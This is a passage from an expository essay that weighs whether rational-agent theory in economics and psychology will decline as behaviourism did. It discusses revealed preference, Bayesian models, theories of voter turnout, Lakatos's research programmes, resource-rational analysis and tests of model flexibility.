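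A maximiser can never benefit from losing an option, since she could have left it alone, but a meliorator can. Nearly all the volunteers in the two-key experiment would have earned more if the experimenters had disconnected key 1. Herrnstein and Prelec apply this to addiction. As people drink more, they enjoy both drinking and everything else less, but drinking may remain the most attractive option each evening. They can therefore be better off if alcohol is unavailable. Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a rival theory in 1988, in which addicts foresee these effects and still maximise their utility over time. On that theory, taking the drug away would make a fully informed addict worse off by her own standards.

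The money-machine results limit Herrnstein's claim. Melioration identifies the situations in which people might fail to maximise, but many people avoided the trap when the payoffs were printed numbers. To predict whether people will avoid it, we also need to know what they can notice and learn, and neither the matching law nor the axioms of utility theory describe that.

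## Four arguments from the comparison with behaviourism

Some people who compare rational-agent theory with behaviourism expect the theory to lose its place as behaviourism did. Others think its users are repeating Skinner's mistake of ignoring what happens inside the agent. But the theory's defenders can also take some comfort from the comparison, because parts of behaviourism are still in use.

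### A single precedent

The simplest argument treats behaviourism as a precedent:

1. Behaviourism was a simple, productive and widely held theory of behaviour, and it lost its leading place.
2. Rational-agent theory is also a simple, productive and widely held theory of behaviour.
3. Therefore, rational-agent theory will probably lose its leading place too.

One case tells us very little about how often such theories fall. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule estimates the chance that something will happen next time from a few past cases. We add 1 to the number of cases in which it happened, and divide by the total number of cases plus 2. With no cases, this gives 1/2. Behaviourism alone raises the estimate to (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3, which seems to support the argument. But the theory of natural selection is also simple, productive and widely held, and biologists still rely on it more than 160 years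 after Darwin published it. Counting it too brings the estimate back to (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 1/2.

Someone could object that natural selection is not a theory of behaviour, but then the answer depends on which theories we count as similar enough. Behaviourism is also a biased choice, since people pick it for the comparison because it fell out of favour.

The argument's defenders can reply by collecting more cases. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that were successful in their day but that scientists later rejected, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. Philosophers use the term "pessimistic induction" for the inference from such cases that current theories will probably be rejected too. This is a better argument, but behaviourism is only one more case, and the induction counts equally against whatever might replace rational-agent theory. It also provides little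 evidence about how useful a theory will be after scientists reject it. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, although physicists have superseded it.

A single failure is more informative if we know its cause. If a bridge collapses because of a badly designed joint, engineers inspect other bridges with the same joint without waiting for a second collapse. The more serious arguments are therefore attempts to find a fault that the two theories share.

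### Preferences as redescriptions of choice

The usual candidate is the neglect of inner causes. Applied to economics, the argument is:

1. Behaviourism failed largely because behaviourists refused to explain behaviour by inner states.
2. Economists who define preferences by choices refuse to do so too.
3. Therefore, their approach will fail for the same reason unless they change it.

Dietrich and List support the first premise with an example from Chomsky's side of the debate about language. If children learned grammar by random trial and error, they would make every possible kind of mistake, but they hardly ever make some kinds. This suggests that something in a child's mind rules those mistakes out.

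The second premise fits Samuelson's aims in 1938. According to Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), Samuelson wanted to remove every reference to utility from economics because nobody could observe it. Economists at the time derived their theory of demand from preferences, and he tried to derive the same results from choices alone. He succeeded only in part. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added the missing condition, which showed that the two approaches have the same implications for what people buy. Afriat later showed how to construct a utility function from a list of purchases, so the work Samuelson began in order to get rid of utility gave economists better tools for estimating it.

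The best-known modern defence of this approach is "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. They were responding to neuroeconomists, who study economic decisions with the methods of psychology and brain science. Gul and Pesendorfer argued that evidence about the brain cannot refute economic models, because the models make no claims about the brain. Dietrich and List find three claims in their paper and match each one to an older kind of behaviourism:

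| Gul and Pesendorfer's claim | Its counterpart |
|---|---|
| Economists should test theories only against evidence about choices. | Psychological behaviourism, which explains behaviour by stimuli, responses and past reinforcement |
| Two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent. | Analytical behaviourism, which equates mental states with dispositions to behave |
| A theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. | Methodological behaviourism, which describes behaviour without modelling mental processes |

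Gul and Pesendorfer may even accept less evidence than Skinner did, since he studied an animal's history as well as its present choices.

Dietrich and List reject all three claims. Scientists often learn to observe things that they could once only guess at, so economists have no reason to assume that choices will always be their only evidence. A theory also doesn't have to be about the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, use broken pots to support theories about how people lived. Whether people maximise anything is an empirical question. Simon suggested that people often take the first option that is good enough, and economists can't dismiss his theory just because it doesn't describe people as maximising something.

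### The case for real preferences

Dietrich and List also offer an argument of their own for treating preferences and beliefs as real mental states:

1. The best theories of economic decisions include something that plays the role of preferences and something that plays the role of beliefs.
2. In a normal science, researchers provisionally accept that whatever their best theories require is real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
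3. Economics is a normal science.
4. Therefore, economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

Physicists accept electrons for this kind of reason, although they see only the trails electrons leave in a cloud chamber. The conclusion does not require economists to study neurons, because Dietrich and List take a preference to be whatever plays the role of motivating an agent's actions, and different brains might fill that role in different ways. They agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to reduce the theory of choice to neuroscience.

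The exception in the second premise matters because many experiments give us independent reasons to doubt expected utility theory. Dietrich and List would answer that a theory can describe a real thing in an idealised way, as a physicist's model of a planet does. But astronomers have evidence of the planet apart from the model, since they can see it through a telescope. If a theory's utility function predicts someone's choices badly, the theory gives little reason to think she has anything much like that function in her head. The argument is more convincing for preferences and beliefs in general, which nearly all the rival theories also include.

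The charge of behaviourism also does not apply to everyone who works with revealed preference. It applies to economists who say that there is nothing behind the choices. An economist may use only choices as evidence and still think that they reveal something else, just as a detective who has only footprints still believes in the person who made them. Dietrich and List consider this position coherent, though unnecessarily restrictive.

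### Wasabi, berries and coffee

Critics argue that preferences cannot simply be choices, because choices also depend on beliefs. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, an economist who concludes that Sam prefers wasabi will be wrong about what Sam orders next time.

Sometimes we can find out what a person wants only by supposing that he has made a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe someone who has just seen a coin land heads six times in a row. He chooses to receive blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, he chooses blueberries for heads and huckleberries for tails. If he believes the gambler's fallacy, that a run of one result makes the other more likely, then both times he has attached the blueberries to the result he thinks more likely. He must therefore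 like them better, and we can predict that he will buy them at a fruit stall. If we say only that he likes to bet on a change, we can't predict which berries he will buy. So even an economist who cares only about forecasting choices has a reason to ascribe beliefs to people.

People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant 2008) mentions preferring one season to another and having preferences about what one would do as emperor of Rome. Game theorists need preferences of this kind. A penalty taker chooses a side of the goal, but he doesn't choose whether he scores, because that also depends on the goalkeeper. To work out which side is best, we need to know how much he values scoring.

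The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the economists against such objections in her paper *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She concedes that they must describe options as the agent understands them, and calls this a "limited mentalism". On this view, Sam chose what she took to be avocado over whatever else she thought was on offer. The economist includes a feature in the description if believing it is present would change what Sam chooses. A preference is still a choice, but between options as the agent sees them.

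In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), Thoma explains that the point is to leave the causes of choice in a black box, not to revive behaviourism in general. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Economists have also applied the theory successfully to rats and pigeons, which presumably decide differently from us. If the theory is only about consistent choices, economists can apply it to all these agents without settling how any of them decides.

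Thoma also argues that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be ordinary mental states. A woman drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste. On Tuesday she has an important meeting and drinks tea to stay calm. To represent her as consistent, a theorist has to distinguish coffee before a meeting from coffee on an ordinary day, and the same for tea. But on Monday she may not have thought about meetings. Her desires for a nice taste and for calm explain what she did, and a detailed ranking of drinks and circumstances adds nothing. Thoma treats the ranking as a summary of the woman's choices that can help us discover those simpler desires.

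Beck answers that a preference does not have to be conscious. It could be the whole mechanism that leads the woman to choose coffee on most days and tea before meetings. Defining a preference by what it does also leaves the details of the mechanism in the black box, so this approach has the same advantages as Thoma's. Beck also doubts that Thoma's limited mentalism avoids talking about motives. The belief that there is a meeting changes the woman's choice because she cares about being calm for it, so an economist who decides which beliefs to include is already using information about what she cares about.

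Suppose an economist has observed the woman only on ordinary days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observed choice. Beck points out that it summarises those choices well but misdescribes the mechanism that produces them. Thoma could reply that preferences include what the woman would choose in other circumstances, so the summary is wrong as well. But the economist can't learn what she would do before a meeting from a record that contains no meetings, and needs other evidence, such as the woman's own account.

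Another dispute is about explanation. If preferring a vegetarian meal just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Skinner made the same complaint about explaining drinking by thirst, so critics are accusing economists of a fault that he found in others. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can explain by unifying, without naming causes. On this view, a utility function might explain a shopper's purchases by showing that hundreds of them fit one simple pattern.

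The argument from economics therefore holds in a limited form. Skinner wanted all of psychology to do without inner causes, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer want this only for economics and leave psychologists free to study the mind. An economist who treats preferences as summaries of choices can do well as long as people's beliefs and circumstances stay much the same. Dietrich and List quote the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who accepts Friedman's approach for "a prespecified and limited domain" but thinks a model meant to work outside that domain should match the processes that produce the choices.

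### Rational models of the mind

Psychologists study those processes, but some of them also use models of ideal reasoning that leave the processes out. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, compare this approach with behaviourism. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Behaviourists set aside the mechanisms behind behaviour, and this limited what they could contribute to psychology.
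2. Many psychologists who use Bayesian models also set these mechanisms aside.
3. Therefore, their contribution will be limited too, unless they combine their models with research on mechanisms.

A Bayesian model describes how an ideal reasoner would revise her beliefs. She multiplies the probability she gave each hypothesis beforehand by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Suppose a child hears someone call a Dalmatian a "dax", in a town where one dog in ten is a Dalmatian. The word might mean "dog" or "Dalmatian", and the child starts out 90% sure that a new word like this means "dog".

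| Dalmatians called "dax" | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "Dalmatian" | Probability that it means "Dalmatian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 99% |

If a new word applied to every dog, it would be a strange coincidence for three examples in a row to be Dalmatians. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum reported in 2007 that young children do interpret a new word more narrowly after three such examples than after one.

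The model predicts this without describing what happens in the child's head. Jones and Love mainly complain that such models are too easy to adjust. In our example, a modeller could instead assume that the child begins 99.9% sure that the word means "dog". After three Dalmatians, the two meanings would then be about equally likely. If children turned out to be that cautious, the modeller could claim success with the new number. They also point out that modellers seldom base their assumptions about the environment on measurements, such as a count of the town's dogs, and rarely compare several Bayesian models of the same task. Jones and Love add that many Bayesian models merely restate older theories that did describe a mechanism.

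The journal published replies alongside the article. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues deny that anyone holds the position Jones and Love attack. They say that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about mental processes and how the brain carries them out, take account of the environment, and compare rival models rigorously. In *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, Gopnik gives her own research as an example. She proposes that children really have models of what causes what, and that Bayesian inference is one of the ways they learn them.

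Other replies took the criticism further. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011) describes Bayesian fundamentalism as one case of a wider habit of declaring people's judgments rational after the results are in. In *Maybe this old dinosaur isn't extinct* (2011), Baetu, Barberia and colleagues agree with Jones and Love about the fault but doubt that Bayesian models can be rescued. They prefer explanations based on learned associations, the tradition that includes Rescorla and Wagner's equation.

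Chater and colleagues' reply answers the second premise well, at least as a description of the field. But they also say that Jones and Love's arguments would be a necessary corrective if Bayesian fundamentalism existed. So the two sides disagree mainly about how many researchers are Bayesian fundamentalists, and the argument still works against any model that fits only because its author chose assumptions that would make it fit. The argument is weaker against Sims and colleagues' ideal learner, because that model accounts for the students' preference for the tempting button and also predicts when people will make fewer such mistakes. A modeller who has only adjusted the starting beliefs to match one set of results has no such further prediction to offer.

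### What outlived behaviourism

Baetu and colleagues' "old dinosaur" suggests a more hopeful use of the comparison:

1. Behaviourism lost its leading place in psychology.
2. Some of its learning rules live on in the theories that replaced it.
3. Therefore, a theory can lose its leading place and keep much of its content, and this could happen to rational-agent theory.

One example is enough here because the conclusion is only that something can happen. One example could not support the argument from precedent, which depended on showing that something was likely.

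The conclusion leaves open which content will last. Behaviourism's account of language mostly did not last. In the comments on Scott Alexander's essay *Behaviorism: Beware Anthropomorphizing Humans* (2011), on the web forum LessWrong, one reader said that behaviourists' models of choice, such as the matching law, consistently account for about 95% of the variance in experiments. Another answered that no school of psychology can predict who will win an election or what people in the street will do next. The first replied that physicists can't predict earthquakes either. If the parts of a theory that survive are those that make accurate predictions under known conditions, Afriat's test has better prospects than the claim that people will play a Nash equilibrium in a game they have never seen. Expected utility theory has already survived in one sense, as the special case of prospect theory in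 which people take probabilities at face value.

Alexander uses the survival of behaviourism to argue against the idea that people are rational agents. He considers its philosophy obsolete but its findings as valuable as ever, now that psychologists study them as reinforcement learning. He takes from Skinner the idea that learning is a small, fast version of evolution. Evolution can produce claws, but it is too slow to produce a skill such as formatting citations. Learning can produce such skills because behaviours spread or die out in a mind according to their consequences, much as mutations do in a population.

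Alexander draws his conclusion from a comparison with evolution. Evolution gave animals habits and appetites that used to help them have more descendants, such as our taste for sugar, rather than the goal of having as many descendants as possible. We follow these habits and appetites even when they no longer help. Alexander writes that minds are likewise "behavior-executors and not utility-maximizers". He illustrates this with a robot programmed to shoot at blue objects. The robot has no goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world, though an observer might think it does. So if we put a lens on its camera that makes yellow things look blue, it will shoot the yellow things and do nothing about the lens.

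Several readers objected. One pointed out that biologists still unify their subject with the idea that animals maximise fitness, although animals do so imperfectly. Another thought that the best model depends on what we want to use it for. Suppose a friend is driving north to get to the grocery store, but the only store is to the south. If we model him as executing a behaviour, we might help him drive north. If we model him as wanting to reach the store but being mistaken about the way, we will tell him to turn round, which he will appreciate.

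Adams and Dickinson's experiments suggest that Alexander is right about only some behaviour. Their rats at first pressed a lever to get sugar pellets, and the pressing tended to become a habit, like the robot's shooting, only after long training.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to use as support for the view that minds don't maximise. Computer scientists usually define its aim as maximising the expected total of future rewards, which is the expected utility formula with rewards in place of utilities. A program that has found that one lever gives a reward nine times in ten and another five times in ten will value them at 0.9 and 0.5, and will mostly press the first. It may learn slowly, or learn the wrong thing, and end up far from the best possible result. Even so, reinforcement learning is the most successful descendant of Skinner's ideas, and it closely resembles the theory that Alexander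 wanted to replace.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The two theories differ most over inner states. Skinner left them out of his explanations, while rational-agent theory, as ordinarily read, explains actions by what people want and believe. Many of the experiments that caused trouble for Skinner are therefore no problem for rational-agent theory. Latent learning in Tolman and Honzik's rats, for example, is what we would expect of animals with beliefs and desires. Instinctive drift, as in the Brelands' raccoon, is a problem for both theories. But rational-agent theory shares the fault that did most to bring behaviourism down only when economists give it a behaviourist interpretation, which they can drop without changing the mathematics.

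Rational-agent theory also has a normative use that behaviourism lacks. Skinner had firm opinions about how a society should use behaviourist methods of changing what people do, but the principle of reinforcement doesn't imply that a pigeon which pecks a disc 73,000 times for no food has made a mistake. Expected utility theory does provide a standard for mistakes, and a pension adviser could go on using it to compare investments even if psychologists stopped using it to describe people. Showing that it is the wrong standard requires arguments about its axioms, which the history of behaviourism doesn't supply.

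Finally, the two theories have faced different competition. Cognitive psychologists offered a new kind of explanation, in which the mind stores and processes information, and Alexander credits them with clever experiments that measured more directly what happens inside the mind. Most rivals of rational-agent theory are much closer to it than cognitive psychology was to behaviourism. Prospect theory still multiplies values by weights, and a hyperbolic discounter still picks the option with the highest value. If rivals like these won, they would incorporate the older theory, and economists would have to learn new formulas but could keep most of their methods.

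Simon's theory that people settle for what is good enough departs further from maximisation, and so does Centaur, which forecasts choices without a utility function. If researchers turned models like Centaur into a theory that people could understand, and it predicted choices well in new circumstances, rational-agent theory would face the kind of competitor that behaviourism did. That would be a much better reason to expect rational-agent theory to lose its place than behaviourism's decline is.

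## When an idealisation has failed

We can't conclude that rational-agent theory has failed just because behaviourism did. Nor can we conclude it from the theory's false assumptions, since every idealisation has some. Six other signs would be better evidence of failure:

- The theory's errors are too large for its users' purpose.
- The errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out.
- Adding realistic detail doesn't shrink the errors.
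- A rival that is no more flexible predicts better, including in new settings.
- The theory's users find out where it applies only after it has failed.
- They repair it after each failure, but the repairs lead to no new predictions.

Good theories can show some of these signs too, so we need to see what each of them is worth.

### Large and systematic errors

An error that ruins one forecast may be harmless in another. Suppose an economist's predictions of how much each household will save are typically £1,000 out. They are useless to a bank considering a loan to one household. But if the errors are random and independent, her prediction of the average over 10,000 households will be only about £10 out, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of households. If instead every prediction is £1,000 too high, the average will be too.

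A known systematic error can be easy to allow for, but it is more serious when correcting it in one case makes it worse in another. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* gives an example from the Zurich experiment, in which students valued a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs at 15.16 francs on average, though its average payoff is 19. An expected utility theorist can reproduce this valuation with the utility function u(x) = x^0.185, under which the value of extra money falls quickly. But under the same function, a 5% chance of 20 francs is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of a franc. People usually value such chances at more than the average payoff. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the median participant valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14.

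This pattern suggests that the theory leaves out something about how people treat probabilities, and prospect theory's decision weights are meant to supply it. Systematic errors therefore count against a theory as it stands, but they also help researchers improve it.

### Why anyone votes

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs applied rational-agent theory to elections. A citizen who votes pays a cost C in time and trouble. Her candidate's victory would bring her a benefit B, but her vote makes a difference only if it decides the election, which has a probability P. Her expected gain from voting is

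R = P × B − C

Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result, the benefit is worth $10,000 to her, and voting costs her $5. Her expected benefit, P × B, is then a tenth of a cent, so she should stay at home. Everyone like her should do the same, yet more than 150 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. At these odds, voting would be worthwhile only if she valued the victory at more than $50 million.

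One reply is that P depends on what other people do. If everyone else stayed at home, a single vote would decide the election, so somebody should vote. But Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1985 that in a large electorate where citizens are unsure how burdensome voting is for one another, the theory still predicts that almost nobody will vote except people who find it no burden.

William Riker and Peter Ordeshook repaired the formula in 1968 by adding a term D, for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen and supporting the political system:

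R = P × B − C + D

If D is worth $6, the citizen gains $1.001 by voting. She would gain $1 even if her vote had no chance of affecting the result, so D explains her decision almost by itself. In *Human Nature in Politics*, Simon (1985) found that political scientists' predictions generally depend more on auxiliary assumptions like this than on the assumption of rationality. He saw the same thing in economics, where two theories get their main prediction by assuming that people make a mistake. Keynes explained lasting unemployment by supposing that workers confuse their money wages with what those wages will buy. Robert Lucas, a much more orthodox economist, explained business cycles by supposing that business people mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods.

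An added assumption is still respectable if it predicts something beyond what it was added to explain. In Riker and Ordeshook's survey data, people who expressed a stronger sense of civic duty were more likely to vote, so D is more than another name for having voted. But if duty stays the same from one election to the next, and P × B is negligible, turnout should hardly change. About two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2020 and under half in the congressional elections of 2022. A theorist who says that people feel less duty to vote for Congress has to explain why.

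The formula also predicts that turnout will fall if voting takes more effort, because some citizens' sense of duty only just outweighs the trouble. Henry Brady and John McNulty confirmed this in Los Angeles County, where officials moved many polling places before an election in 2003. They estimated that moving a polling place lowered turnout by 1.85 percentage points. Evidence from Switzerland fits the prediction less well. Patricia Funk found that when Swiss cantons made voting easier by introducing postal voting, overall turnout barely changed, and turnout did worse in small communities than in large ones. She suggested that people in small places had voted partly so that their neighbours would see them do it.

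To test how being observed affects turnout, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to households in Michigan before a 2006 primary. Turnout was 29.7% among people who got no letter and 31.5% among those whose letter reminded them of their civic duty. It was 37.8% among those whose letter listed whether they and their neighbours had voted in past elections and promised an updated list after the primary. Riker and Ordeshook's formula does not imply that the letter listing voting records should work so much better than the reminder of civic duty. Researchers had to replace a general sense of duty with something more specific that they could vary.

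### Green and Shapiro's critique

Turnout was a leading example in Donald Green and Ian Shapiro's *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), which also covered research on collective action, legislatures and competition between parties. Green and Shapiro concluded that very little of what rational choice theorists had said about politics was both new and well supported by evidence.

Green and Shapiro blamed this on how the theorists worked. In their account, theorists often built models to fit facts they already knew. They made predictions too vague to fail, looked for supporting examples, and declared the theory inapplicable wherever it did badly. Green and Shapiro thought these habits came from starting with a theory that was supposed to explain everything, rather than with a problem to explain.

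Several political scientists replied in a special issue of *Critical Review*, republished as a book in 1996. Morris Fiorina argued that the theory is most useful when the stakes are high and few people are involved. Someone whose choice makes almost no difference has little reason to work out the best option, so turnout is an unfair test. That gives a reason for the restriction beyond excusing one failure. But economists also apply the theory to cheap groceries, where a mistake costs very little, and it often does fairly well.

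Other defenders wanted the theory to explain changes in turnout, not its level. The Los Angeles result supports them, but the Swiss one shows that even changes can be hard to predict. Dennis Chong replied more generally that a theory is replaced only by a better theory, and that Green and Shapiro had not offered one.

### Repairs that lead somewhere

In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, by how it changes when facts conflict with it. Its supporters keep a hard core of claims and instead adjust a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of these predictions succeed. It is degenerating if the adjustments only accommodate facts that already conflicted with it.

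The history of Newton's theory of gravity includes both kinds of repair. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving quite as the theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to it. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the sun. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Supposing an extra planet was equally sensible both times, and astronomers could tell the good repair from the bad one only by looking for the planets.

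A different repair to the theory of turnout does better than Riker and Ordeshook's by Lakatos's standard. In 2007 Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan assumed that voters care a little about other people. Suppose a citizen thinks her candidate's victory would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in total. A one in ten million chance of deciding the election is then worth $3,000. If she values a stranger's dollar at one five-hundredth of her own, that chance is worth $6 to her, which is more than the $5 cost of voting. In a country ten times as large, her chance of deciding the election would be roughly ten times smaller, but ten times as many people would benefit. The repair therefore implies that turnout need not collapse in large electorates, and that people will vote for what they think is good for the country more than for their own finances. Survey evidence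 broadly fits, but political scientists had much of it before 2007, so the repair deserves less credit for it than Le Verrier does for Neptune.

In *Better than a bet*, Davis (2022) worries about repairs to rational choice models in the study of international relations. He quotes a recipe from the economist Colin Camerer: start with a bold prediction of standard game theory, think of plausible explanations if people behave differently, and extend the theory to include them. Davis thinks a theory extended this way will end up full of contradictions.

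The recipe worked, however, in a study of people's first moves in unfamiliar games by Liang and Drew Fudenberg, which Liang (2025) describes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. They began with a model in which each player picks the best reply to an opponent she assumes is choosing at random. A machine-learning algorithm predicted people's moves better, so they looked at the games that the algorithm got right and the model got wrong. In all of them, players had avoided risk. When they added risk aversion to the model, it predicted moves in the old games as well as the algorithm did, and it also did well on new games.

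### Optimal use of a limited mind

Resource-rational analysis is the most ambitious attempt to repair the idealisation by adding detail. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that people make the best use of limited time and computing power. Even when the mind's limits are known, a vast number of mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so Lieder and Griffiths look for the one that would do best within those limits. That mechanism may violate the axioms of expected utility theory, because obeying them would take too much thought.

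*Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives the formula. The resource-rationality of a mental strategy h, for a brain B in an environment E, is

RR(h, E, B) = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and resources used

People should use whichever strategy scores highest among those their brains can carry out. This is still expected utility maximisation, but the options are now ways of thinking.

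Suppose a contestant has to guess the number of sweets in a jar and loses a penny for every sweet her guess is off by. Her first guess is off by 32. Each second of thought halves the error but takes effort that she values at 6p. The first second saves her 16p and the next saves 8p, so both are worth the effort. A third would save only 4p, so she stops with her guess still off by 8. Her answer remains too close to her first guess, as people's estimates often do. Psychologists call this the anchoring bias and usually regard it as an error.

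The worry is that a modeller can choose the cost of thinking to fit whatever the agent does. If the contestant stops 8 sweets out, he can infer that thinking costs her between 4p and 8p a second. If she had stopped 4 out, he would have inferred between 2p and 4p, and still called her resource-rational. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) models agents who choose a program to make their decisions and lose utility for its complexity, and notes that a theorist can easily set these losses so that the agents choose a particular program. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Sims and Jacobs complain that the resource-rational approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint", so that the limits in models of different mental abilities often have nothing in common.

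Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, accepts that the general assumption that people do as well as their constraints allow is unfalsifiable. If a constraint is anything psychological that hampers performance, the assumption is always true. He considers this an advantage, because an experiment can then only be evidence about which constraints people have. On this view, all the predictions come from particular claims about memory, time or attention, rather than from the general assumption.

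Some of those claims are testable. The modeller who has seen the contestant stop 8 sweets out can predict what she will do if the penalty rises to 2p a sweet. The third second of thought would then save her 8p and the fourth only 4p. Since each second costs her between 4p and 8p, she should think for exactly one second longer and stop 4 out. In experiments of this kind, reported in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues varied the penalties for time and for error independently. People adjusted their first guesses less when the penalty for time was higher, and more when the penalty for error was higher. The researchers had set these penalties themselves, so they could not have chosen them afterwards to fit the results.

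Demands on mental resources are harder to set or measure. Dimov (2020), in *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis*, points out that even the simplest behaviour involves most of the mind, which makes it hard to study one component at a time.

*Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends the programme by comparing it with research on gravity. Astronomers calculated how the planets would move if the forces already included were the only ones that mattered, and each discrepancy with the observed motion led them to another force. Similarly, psychologists can work out what an ideal agent would do, use people's departures from that behaviour to identify a limit such as a short memory, and then calculate the best behaviour given that limit.

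He also argues for starting with an ideal agent rather than a severely limited one. "People are ideally rational" is like "all ravens are black" in that one counterexample refutes it, but no number of favourable cases proves it. A researcher who starts with it and adds limits only when the evidence requires them can find out that she was wrong, whereas one who starts with too many limits may never meet evidence that one of them is unnecessary. This argument concerns the long run of inquiry and doesn't imply that the next model will predict better than the last. The comparison with gravity also includes Vulcan, a planet that astronomers proposed to explain Mercury's orbit but that did not exist. Likewise, a proposed limit on memory may not be real unless psychologists can find other effects of it.

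Even a change that makes a model fit the data better may not improve the answer the user needs. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) compares models of demand for competing products. The richer models fit each product's market share better, but their estimates of how strongly sales respond to prices were no better. The extra detail would not have helped a firm decide whether to raise its prices.

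### Rivals, flexibility and new settings

A rival can predict better because it is closer to the truth or because it can fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, developed a way to tell these apart. They generated 100 random sets of answers to the Zurich gambles, requiring only that a plainly better gamble always got a higher value. They adjusted each theory to fit each set and divided its remaining error by the error of a naive rule that predicted the average payoff. They call the average of these ratios the theory's restrictiveness. It is 0 for a theory that can fit anything and 1 for a theory that fits the random answers no better than the naive rule.

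Prospect theory with three adjustable numbers had a restrictiveness of 0.29, meaning that it removed about 71% of the naive rule's error on invented answers. It removed 95% of the removable error on the students' real answers, so much of its success, though not all, came from flexibility. The probability weights seem to matter more than the curved value function. When Fudenberg and colleagues kept only the weights, restrictiveness rose to 0.49 and completeness fell only from 95% to 91%.

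*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* asks how well each theory would have predicted the students' answers if nobody had adjusted it to them. It draws the adjustable numbers at random from a distribution based on published estimates. The naive rule here is the midpoint between a gamble's two prizes:

| Theory | Adjustable numbers | Completeness when fitted | Completeness with published values |
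|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 0 | 49% | 49% |
| Expected utility | 1 | 62% | 52% |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 63% | 2% |
| Prospect theory | 3 | 97% | 64% |

Disappointment aversion is a theory in which people usually give the better prize less weight than its probability because they fear missing it. Almost all of its respectable-looking score came from the fitting. Prospect theory's lead over expected utility theory shrinks from 35 percentage points to 12. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prospect theory, because a forecaster would use a best guess for each number rather than a random draw.

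A fairer comparison tests theories with the same number of adjustable parameters on many groups of people. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) collected valuations of gambles from 44 groups of participants and compared each theory's error with that of a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. Within a group, the error of expected utility theory with one parameter was 1.21 times the random forest's on average. A version of prospect theory with one parameter, for the shape of the probability weights, predicted the valuations better, with an error 1.12 times the random forest's.

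The random forest predicted better than either theory within most groups, but it did worse when Andrews and colleagues fitted it to one group and tested it on another. They divided each method's error in the new group by the lowest error any of their methods achieved when fitted to that group. 90% of these ratios lay between 1.02 and 2.62 for the full version of prospect theory, and between 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. Expected utility theory also avoided the largest errors.

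Both kinds of method transferred about equally well between groups that had faced the same gambles. The random forest did worse on gambles unlike those it had learned from, where a theory about prizes and probabilities still gives some guidance. The gap narrowed when the researchers fitted the methods to three groups instead of one, so a much broader set of training data might close it. Models such as Centaur learn from far more varied experiments than these.

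### Limits stated beforehand

An idealisation starts to fail when its users can tell where it applies only by seeing where it has worked. Finding a limit is not itself a failure, because every idealisation has limits. Liang reports that economic models predict nearly as well as machine learning for some problems, such as valuing gambles with known odds, but much worse for others, such as gambles with unknown odds. She considers it an open question whether anyone can systematically tell the two kinds of problem apart.

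One way to make progress on this is to state conditions that a researcher can check without looking at the choices themselves. Davis expects governments to act more rationally when mistakes are likely to destroy them, when information is easy to get, when they agree about what causes what, and when their institutions correct individual biases. His example of severe competition is Europe between about 1450 and 1550. Castles had protected small feudal states because starving out one castle after another cost too much. Once better cannon could breach the walls, the number of independent states fell sharply. A historian can count how many states disappeared in a period before asking how rationally the others behaved. Herrnstein's theory of melioration gives a similar condition for individuals, since it predicts poor choices when choosing an option changes its later returns.

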